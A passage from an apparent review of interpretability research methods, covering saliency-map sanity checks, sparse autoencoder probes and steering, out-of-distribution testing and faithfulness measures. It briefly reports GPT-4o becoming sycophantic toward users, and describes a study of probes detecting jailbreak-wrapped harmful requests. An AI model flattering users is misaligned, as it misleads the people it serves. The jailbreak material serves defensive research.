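Adebayo and colleagues ran their main test on Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting nearest the output and continuing until all the weights were random, and redrew the maps after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned about birds.

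The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. The same happened with smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change, so these two methods passed the test.

Integrated gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient gave more confusing results. The outline of the bird remained visible after several steps. The researchers measured similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. When they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the class, the maps from the damaged network stayed similar to the originals. When they included this sign, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the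 top layers. A person looking at the outline could easily have missed that the map had lost the information about sign.

The reason is visible in the formula for multiplying the input by the gradient:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $S$ is the score for the class, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the gradient is. Even a random gradient produces a speckled picture of the digit. A viewer who recognises the digit may conclude that the network relied on it, but the shape came from the input.

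Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why some maps look like drawings of edges. They considered a very small network that passes one filter of three by three weights over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. For a pixel away from the border, the gradient of the output $f$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where the $w$'s are the filter's weights and each $a$ is 1 if the network's unit at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of active units around it, so the map has the same value throughout. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the map. This happens even if the weights are random. The researchers suggest only tentatively that something similar occurs in networks with many layers.

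In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data instead of altering the weights. The networks they trained memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. They compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stayed the same after that could not have explained how the scans related to the correct diagnoses.

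They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and no model, so it can't explain a network's decision, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. If a paper labelled that output a "saliency map", many readers would probably accept it as an explanation, because they expect the network to rely on the edges of the bird.

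Adebayo and colleagues present these tests as sanity checks, not as "a verdict on existing methods". A map that doesn't depend on the learned weights might still reveal something about the network's design. But it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned, which rules out debugging, one of the main proposed uses of saliency maps.

Passing the randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) follows good practice by reporting correlations between maps before and after randomisation as well as example pictures. It takes the low correlations as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but they show only that the maps depend on the weights. A method that scrambled the weights into a meaningless pattern would also produce low correlations.

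### Features and graphs in language models

In work on language models, the visualisation is now often a feature dashboard. Each dashboard is a page about one feature of a sparse autoencoder, typically with a short label and the passages of text in which the feature is most active. An attribution graph joins features with arrows to show how they contributed to a particular output.

Reading a dashboard is very close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues did with BERT. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features with a single meaning, so the illusion may be less common than it was for BERT's neurons. But the top passages from one collection of text can't show whether a feature has a single meaning, since neuron 221 also had a clear meaning in each collection.

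Some researchers have tested whether such features give control over a model. AxBench, a benchmark published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, compared ways of steering a language model, for instance by strengthening a feature so that the model writes about a chosen subject. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning often did better than the interpretability methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise conclude that steering with sparse autoencoders underperforms simpler baselines. They also cite a March 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and said it would give research on them lower priority.

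These results show that a convincing label is not enough to support a claim that a feature can be used to control a model. Researchers who make this claim should compare their method with prompting the model to behave differently. The labels on dashboards may still be correct, because steering is a demanding test and a feature could describe part of a model well but be a poor way to control it.

Attribution graphs can also be hard to act on. Orgad and colleagues note that much research on the mechanisms of language models is about how they predict a single next word or word fragment, whereas people use them to produce long answers. They also argue that a developer looking for the cause of a failure needs something more specific and legible than the finding that two layers interact. A graph may contain hundreds of accurate details without showing the developer what to change. *Explanation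 Multiplicity* also reports that circuit-level conclusions are unstable, which is another reason not to rely on one attractive graph.

Studying a model's internals can still be useful. Orgad and colleagues give several examples of work that led to tested actions, including Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of its model Claude. In that audit, the researchers had a purpose for looking inside the model and a decision that their findings could inform.

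### Stating the task and the audience

Even a faithful visualisation can be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map adds nothing, because she needs to know whether it is likely to be cancer and what to do next. The map's designers could have discovered this before building it by writing down which decision it was supposed to improve.

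Information that helps one person may be useless to another. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data, the passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save someone's life, and a court needs to establish who is responsible for the damage. A heat map over the camera image might help the developer, but it would not answer the court's question.

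Papers rarely mention that people also differ in what they are allowed to change. A developer who finds a fault can alter the training data. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a doctor using the finished system may want it to obey a safety rule but have no authority to retrain it. An explanation that identifies which training examples caused the fault is of little use to her unless she can pass it on to someone who can act.

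For the spam filter from earlier, a statement of the task and the audience might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | 100 messages that the filter has blocked, of which 80 are spam and 20 are genuine |
| Decision | Release the message or keep it blocked |
| Score | Number of correct decisions, with spam and genuine messages also counted separately |
| Baseline | Decisions by similar administrators who see only the filter's verdict |
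| Result that counts as failure | A gain of fewer than five correct decisions, or fewer genuine messages released |
| Role | Email administrator |
| Expertise | Experienced with email, no training in machine learning |
| Authority to act | Can release messages, can't change the filter |

Such a statement is most useful for claims about trust. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 59 per cent of the 34 respondents named enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations, and the paper gives "helps trust" as an example of a vague claim. That claim is vague because trust is good only when the model deserves it. Gilpin and colleagues warn that people can come to trust a system that isn't trustworthy, and a persuasive but false explanation can cause this.

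For example, suppose that administrators without an explanation release 12 of the 20 genuine messages and 6 of the 80 spam messages. They make 86 correct decisions and agree with the filter 82 times. Another group sees the same messages with suspicious words highlighted. The highlighting looks convincing, so they release only 4 genuine messages and no spam. They agree with the filter 96 times but make only 84 correct decisions. A researcher who measured trust by agreement would report a large success, although the group with highlighting made slightly worse decisions.

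Instead of writing "our method helps users trust the model", the researchers could write: "Email administrators with no training in machine learning will make at least five more correct decisions per 100 blocked messages when they see highlighted words than when they see only the filter's verdict, without releasing fewer genuine messages." An experiment could show that this claim is false. Given Langer's result, it would be sensible to add a third group who see words highlighted at random. If this group improves just as much, the information in the explanation did not cause the improvement.

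A paper that specifies its task and audience makes a claim about fewer people. An experiment with email administrators provides little evidence about doctors, which may frustrate a researcher who hopes a method will be useful in many fields. But leaving out which users took part does not make a claim about users in general any better supported.

### The case for exploration

Not every paper should have to report all this. Researchers often look at a network without knowing what they will find, and they may not be able to name a task until they have found it. Others study networks to understand them, as astronomers study stars.

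Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether its findings guide decisions outside the field, but they don't ask for immediate applications and they call exploratory work "imperative". One of their examples is a 2021 study in which Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers in language models work like a memory, matching a pattern in the text to stored information. The study recommended no particular action, but other researchers later used the idea to develop methods for editing what a model has learned.

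Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that "understanding what a model is doing may itself be the goal", so they can demand a real application and a test with users only when researchers claim that their work helps someone. Researchers who claim in their introduction that a method will make hospitals safer should still test it with doctors, even if they later describe the work as basic science.

Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. They ask researchers to choose a "North Star", a meaningful intermediate goal on the way to making advanced AI go well, and a proxy task that gives them empirical feedback. One such task is to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Another is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. A project can begin with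 open-ended curiosity, they say, but researchers should eventually validate its findings on a proxy task.

In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues that an objective task makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, and so helps them reach true conclusions. But true conclusions may still be useless, so he says the task should also be a reasonable stand-in for something that matters. He denies that this means doing only applied research.

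Not everyone accepts the second reason. A commenter on the original post objected that thinking about impact steers people away from important science, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their discoveries would change. At a workshop, Bau (2025) responded to Nanda's post with *In Defense of Curiosity*, which tells the story of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to practical insights.

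Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also defends free exploration. He wants the field to remain "creative, chaotic", with careful theory alongside wild experiments, and he likes that the thrill of discovery often comes before applications. He has seen several neglected subjects, including neural networks, become central to AI, and he worries about steering people away from a topic that turns out to matter. He points out that people thought number theory was irrelevant until modern encryption needed it.

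Potts does not think curiosity is enough, however. He asks for stronger theory, analyses of phenomena that people care about, and more concrete improvements to models. He admits that he can't point to a success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with its users too readily, people detected the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's mechanisms played a part.

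The comparison with number theory is a good argument against requiring every finding to be useful, but findings still need to be tested. Number theorists proved many theorems for which they had no application. Newton and Darwin made claims that evidence could contradict, even though they could not foresee the consequences of their work. A researcher who says that neuron 221 detects song titles is making a factual claim about BERT, which needs to hold for more than one collection of sentences even if it is never useful.

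This suggests that exploratory papers can do without an outside user or a practical benefit, but not without evidence that the pattern is real. Their authors should at least report:

- how they chose the examples, how many they looked at and how many showed no pattern;
- some examples chosen at random, including cases where the neuron or feature was only moderately active;
- which collections the examples came from, and whether the pattern appeared in a different kind of collection;
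- what the same display shows for something that should not have the proposed meaning, such as a random direction or an edge detector;
- who judged the pattern and whether they knew what they were supposed to find;
- a result that would lead them to abandon the interpretation.

Most of this takes little work. The judges in the BERT experiment read 87 sets of ten sentences, which was enough to show that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. An exploratory paper without such a comparison can still include the picture, but it should call its interpretation a hypothesis in the abstract as well as in the limitations section.

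## How should accuracy be reported, including on unfamiliar data?

When researchers claim that a method works, they usually report an accuracy score. For the spam filter from earlier, the score could measure any of these:

- how often the filter itself sorts messages correctly;
- how much accuracy a readable model, such as a short list of rules, gains or loses against the best neural network available;
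- how well people can do a practical task with an interpretability tool, such as finding messages that ask for money, compared with the simplest other way of doing it.

A good score on one of these measures is not evidence of a good score on the others. For example, a tool built on an excellent filter may still find payment requests less reliably than a list of keywords does.

Papers should report each score on out-of-distribution (OOD) data as well, meaning data from a source or situation unlike the data researchers used to train the model or find the explanation. For example, a mail filter trained on last year's messages has to sort next year's. People often accept a readable model that is less accurate because they hope it will make fewer absurd mistakes in new conditions, and only a test in new conditions can show whether it does. Interpretability tools are supposed to help with problems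 nobody has seen before, so a score on familiar data leaves out the cases that matter most.

### High accuracy for the wrong reason

The network that told birds from dogs by their backgrounds was accurate for the wrong reason, and language models can be too. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether one implies or contradicts the other. On popular datasets for this task, models could often find the right answer from only one of the sentences, as Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Accuracy on these datasets is therefore not evidence that a model compares the meanings of the two sentences.

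A test set in which neither sentence gives the answer away would expose this shortcut. Even if the model passed, her explanation could still be wrong, because the model might rely on another shortcut that works on both sets.

Researchers should compare a readable model, such as a rule list, with a strong alternative. If they compare it only with an old or badly tuned network, readability will appear not to reduce accuracy. They should give both models the same training data and similar tuning, and choose the best network using validation data kept separate from the test set. Then they should test both models on familiar and unfamiliar messages. Suppose the rule list sorts 93 per cent of familiar messages correctly and the network 96 per cent, but on mail from a new customer the list scores 90 per cent and the network 88. The paper should report both that the list is three points less accurate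 on familiar mail and that it is two points more accurate on unfamiliar mail.

Some readable models also use human input. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts chosen by experts and uses them to reach its answer. Lee and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays in which performance improved significantly after experts edited the model's predictions. That score measures the model and the experts together, so readers also need the model's score without the edits. The experts' concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets, which is another reason to ask for an OOD score.

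### When an explanation stops describing the model

On unfamiliar data, the model may make more mistakes, or the explanation may stop matching what the model does. These are separate failures and need separate measurements. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ a simpler model offered as an explanation of it, and $y$ the correct answer for an input $x$. On a set of data $D$:

$$\text{accuracy} = P_D\big(f(x) = y\big) \qquad \text{agreement} = P_D\big(g(x) = f(x)\big)$$

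If the accuracy of the filter $f$ falls from 96 to 70 per cent on French mail but the explanation $g$ still predicts 95 per cent of its verdicts, the filter has failed and the explanation may help someone find out why. If the filter stays at 96 per cent but $g$ predicts only 70 per cent of its verdicts, the explanation has failed. Comparing the accuracy of $f$ and $g$ would not show how often they agree. Two filters that are each right 75 per cent of the time could disagree on half of all messages if they never made a mistake on the same one.

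Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, directly measured agreement between simplified networks and the originals. Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. Conclusions about the simplified network apply to the original only if the two behave alike.

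The researchers trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting at most 10 deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket. They were nearly perfect on strings with new arrangements of brackets, but only about 75 per cent accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

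Friedman and colleagues then reduced part of the networks' attention mechanism to as few as four dimensions. On arrangements from the training data, the simplified networks made the same prediction as the originals almost 100 per cent of the time. On new arrangements, their predictions differed considerably from those of the originals, which still got nearly everything right. Anyone who had studied only the simplified networks would have underestimated how well the originals handled new arrangements.

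Another simplification made the network attend only to the position with the highest attention score. It matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone relying on it there would have made the opposite mistake and expected too much of the original network.

A similar gap appeared in larger networks trained to complete Java code. The researchers counted only cases in which the original network was correct, to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the model. The simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst result came from simplifying a single attention head that helped the network repeat a name from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated names fell to 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the other languages. But there was no visible gap for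 Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket. So the same kind of shift can make an explanation fail in one task but not in another. The networks were all small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

### Explanations that agree across sources

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, studied saliency maps for wildlife-camera photos of animals. They tested networks on each of four camera locations in turn, treating it as a new data source. With ordinary training, the maps' average fidelity, the study's measure of explanation quality, fell from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on new ones. It also fell with two training methods designed to cope with such shifts, from 0.742 to 0.597 and from 0.612 to 0.520.

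The method with the smallest fall also had the lowest fidelity in both conditions, so reporting only the fall would have made it look best. Li and colleagues say the specialised methods gave less robust explanations than ordinary training. Their scores don't fully support this, since one of those methods did slightly better than ordinary training on new locations.

They proposed training networks for what they call distributional explanation consistency. Take two images, $x_e$ and $x_{e'}$, that show the same kind of animal but come from different cameras. Blend them in proportions $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, and compare the explanation of the blend with a blend of the two explanations:

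$$\mathcal{D}\Big[\,g\big(\tau x_e + (1-\tau)x_{e'}\big),\;\; \tau g(x_e) + (1-\tau)g(x_{e'})\,\Big]$$

Here $g(x)$ is the explanation for image $x$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is any measure of the difference between two explanations. A small difference means the explanations are consistent. Training penalizes large differences, so people don't need to mark the right parts of each image by hand.

With this training, accuracy on new camera locations rose from 46.1 to 53.0 per cent, and on a second image collection from 77.5 to 79.5 per cent. These gains are good evidence that the model improved, but weaker evidence that its explanations did. A map that spread its scores evenly over every image would be perfectly consistent but explain nothing, so Li and colleagues had to add another penalty to prevent such maps. They also treat maps that highlight tree branches as unreliable, but such a map, like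 the asthma finding, may correctly describe a faulty model.

Later work has made OOD tests part of the standard advice. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing explanations on held-out distributions and on inputs altered to challenge them, citing Friedman and colleagues. Lee and colleagues describe a newer example, in which researchers used chat data to identify a "refusal" feature in a language model, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

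### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

An accurate interpretability tool may still be no better than a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained probes on the language model Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. Some probes used 16 or 128 SAE features. The baselines applied five standard methods directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs.

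The researchers expected SAEs to help most when data were poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For each task, they also chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score, because trying many SAE versions and reporting the best would have favoured SAEs. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. If SAEs were useful, adding them should have raised the average test score.

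With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes were the best choice for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also gave no meaningful improvement when the researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, or the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 per cent. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This corrupted the validation data too, so they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

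To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the researchers used eight tasks with 300 altered test examples each. They translated some prompts, changed how names were written in others, and replaced some historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probe. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English.

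They also showed that a weak baseline can make a method look successful. Their main probes read only the activations at the end of a text, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When they let the SAE probes, but not the baselines, use the whole text, the SAE probes won 19.6 per cent of the time. When they gave the baselines a good way to use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from the unequal comparison.

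SAEs had some successes. For example, one feature was better than logistic regression at judging sentences that were probably mislabelled in a well-known grammar dataset, though logistic regression had also helped to find these sentences. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier.

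Newer SAEs have not clearly reversed this result. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beats earlier ones on SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values came within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones on one probing test, so even a decent score may depend little on what an SAE has learned.

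### Detecting harmful requests

In the March 2025 update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a similar test on a safety task. They trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak (text designed to get round a chatbot's refusals).

They used some jailbreaks for training and kept others for the OOD test. They also added harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous-sounding passage. The OOD test used different tricks for these too, such as asking for synonyms. It also drew its prompts from different datasets. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the OOD set 3,850.

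A linear probe that used all the activations was nearly perfect, even on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. A probe that used a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the OOD set, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse on the OOD set than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAEs discarded relevant information.

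The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because Smith and colleagues had used SAEs to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and had then removed these differences. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to rely on the formatting and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment showed about SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly divided the activations into understandable features might not produce probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implied the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. A commenter in the same discussion suggested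 predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, because the labels for harmful intent came from people and the model may use a slightly different concept.

Marks suggests that a probe used only to classify prompts should count as an ordinary baseline, not as an interpretability method. This objection is convincing for broad claims about SAEs, but someone who needs to detect harmful requests should still use the linear probe.

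*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear probes, like SAEs, fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Sparse coding, an older technique, still recovered the underlying concepts. DeepMind's near-perfect result therefore holds for the jailbreaks and datasets it tested, and the ranking of methods could change on a different kind of unfamiliar data.

### Steering compared with prompting

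*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting a concept in text as well as the steering methods mentioned earlier. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them, such as a fluent one that ignores the instruction, scores zero overall.

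| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
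| LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights | not applicable | 0.615 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so success at one task is poor evidence of success at the other. A word-count baseline detected concepts almost as well as the best methods. Wu and colleagues explain that it exploits regularities in the examples, which they generated with language models. A detector could therefore score above 0.9 on these examples but fail to recognise the same concept in text written by people. An out-of-distribution test on human-written text would show whether it does fail.

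The results also varied across models and layers. ReFT-r1 scored close to prompting in one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698), but far below it in the later layer of the larger model (0.401 against 1.072).

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly caused the SAEs' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by matching SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. With the new labels, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA's score from AxBench but still trailed prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also worked in a layer they had not used to develop it.

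This improves on the original SAE result, but the comparison with LoRA is weak. The new labels also raised prompting's score and might have raised LoRA's, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA. They also kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts without regard to how well the SAE represented them. The results support the narrower claim that SAEs can steer a model fairly well towards concepts for which researchers have found a good feature.

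### A method that wins only on familiar data

Suppose researchers use three methods to find messages that ask for money. They train all three on English mail, then test them on 1,000 new English messages and 1,000 French ones. Half the messages in each set ask for money, so guessing would score 50 per cent. These numbers are invented:

| Method | English messages (in-distribution) | French messages (OOD) |
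|---|---|---|
| Probe on SAE features | 95% | 78% |
| Linear probe on activations | 93% | 86% |
| List of English keywords | 88% | 55% |
| SAE probe minus linear probe | +2 points | −8 points |

The researchers estimate the uncertainty in these differences from the messages that only one of the two probes got right. On the English messages, the SAE probe alone was right 45 times and the linear probe alone 25 times, and the 95 per cent interval for the SAE probe's advantage is about 0.4 to 3.6 points. On the French messages, the SAE probe alone was right 50 times and the linear probe alone 130 times, and the interval for the linear probe's advantage is 5.4 to 10.6 points.

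The researchers can claim that "the SAE probe found payment requests slightly more accurately than a linear probe in English mail, but less accurately in French mail." These results don't show that the SAE probe is better in general, or that linear probes are more accurate on every kind of unfamiliar mail. The intervals account only for variation in the choice of test messages, and retraining the probes with another random seed might change the result.

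An email service can use the two scores to choose a probe if it knows how much of its mail will be French. The SAE probe is two points more accurate than the linear probe on English messages and eight points less accurate on French ones, so the two are equally accurate overall when 20 per cent of the mail is French. Above that share, the service should choose the linear probe, assuming that all mistakes are equally bad. If the paper had reported only the English result, a service with mostly French mail would have chosen the wrong probe.

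### Choosing and describing the shift

The unfamiliar test data should resemble the data the method will be used on. If researchers claim that a probe will catch new jailbreaks, they should test it on jailbreaks absent from its training data, preferably stronger ones. Testing it on prompts in another language would test a different claim. They should also choose the test data before seeing any results on it, or they may pick data that happens to favour their method.

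A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data is easier to explain if only one thing has changed. In the bracket experiment, the test strings with familiar arrangements were much shorter than the training strings, so length could have caused a drop on new arrangements. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested short and long strings with new arrangements separately. DeepMind changed both the datasets and the jailbreaks, which made the test realistic but left it unclear which change hurt the SAE probes more.

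A paper that reports a test on altered prompts should say how the prompts were altered, because two such tests could differ greatly in difficulty. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared several ways of altering 1,000 prompts across 27 SAEs. In every SAE, changing the context or the text wrapped around a prompt shifted the active features more than local edits did.

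Researchers should also check that the original labels are still correct after an input is changed. A harmful request is still harmful when a jailbreak is added, but it can become harmless if the prompt asks for its word count instead of an answer. If the researchers kept the old label in that case, they would count a correct prediction as a mistake. Masking part of an input to test an explanation can also create unfamiliar inputs, even when the researchers meant to stay in-distribution.

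For the payment-request experiment, a sufficient description might read: "We trained every method on English customer mail from January to June and chose all settings on English validation messages. The OOD set contains 1,000 French messages from the same customers and months. Two French speakers labelled them without seeing any predictions. The spam filter itself sorted 96 per cent of the English messages correctly and 91 per cent of the French ones." Readers can see from the last sentence how much accuracy the model lost on the French messages, which helps them judge how much of a probe's drop in accuracy is due to the probe.

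## How can a paper show that its explanation matches the model?

Researchers can check a spam filter's decisions against labelled messages, but they have no list of its true reasons for blocking each one, so they test explanations indirectly. If three words led the filter to block a message, removing them should make it much less confident that the message is spam. Researchers should test claims about a network's internals in a similar way, by changing a component that is supposed to matter and seeing what happens to the output.

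### Why convincing explanations need testing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should test whether an explanation is faithful separately from whether it is plausible, meaning convincing to people. One of their examples is a system with a second component that writes reasons for the model's decisions. If developers train this component on reasons written by people, its output will read well, but the training does not ensure that it matches what the model computed. They also imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

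Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests. People can't judge whether an explanation is correct, because if they knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers also shouldn't score an explanation against words that people have marked as evidence for the right answer, since a model's wrong answers need explaining too. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be interpretable by design. Some researchers considered attention weights inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

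Like Pinto and Paquette, they don't accept better user decisions as evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the explanations that highlight content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the model used. Such a system could also pass forward simulation, the test that Pinto and Paquette prefer. A person who recognises an obvious spam message and sees only commas highlighted could guess that the filter let it through.

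### Removing words and keeping words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, offer two simple measures for text. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x \setminus r$ is the input without those words, and $m(r)_j$ is the probability when the model sees only those words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low. The name is confusing, because a lower score means that the words come closer to being sufficient.

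Suppose the spam filter gives a 12-word message a probability of 0.90 of being spam. Without the three top-ranked words the probability is 0.30, and with only those three it is 0.80. When the researchers remove three random words instead, it is 0.75 on average. The scores are:

- comprehensiveness: 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60
- sufficiency: 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10
- comprehensiveness of three random words: 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15
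- margin over random removal: 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45

The margin is the most informative of these numbers. Deleting a quarter of any message's words removes some information, so part of the 0.60 doesn't depend on which words the explanation chose. Sufficiency also needs a random baseline, measured by keeping three random words. If that baseline were 0.78, the explanation's 0.80 would be unimpressive.

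Three words is an arbitrary number, though. *RISE* (2018) proposed two measures for images, deletion and insertion, that avoid choosing one. For deletion, researchers remove pixels in order of importance, most important first, and plot the model's probability as they go. For insertion, they start from an empty image and add pixels in the same order. The score in each case is the area under the curve:

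$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 m(x \setminus r_k)_j \, dk \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 m(r_k)_j \, dk$$

where $r_k$ is the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the input. A good explanation has a small deletion area, because the probability collapses early, and a large insertion area. Both measures also work on words. With some invented values added for the spam message, the curves might look like this:

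| Words removed or added | Remove top-ranked first | Remove in random order | Add top-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

The random order also gives a baseline for insertion. Adding three random words to an empty message leaves the same kind of input as removing nine random words from the full one, so the expected area is again 0.55. The third column also gives the missing baseline for sufficiency. Keeping three random words gives 0.40, so the baseline sufficiency score is 0.50, compared with 0.10 for the explanation.

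DeYoung and colleagues also average over several sizes, removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. They report what happens when the words have random scores, averaged over ten runs. These are their results for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

| Method | Agreement with words people marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
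| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

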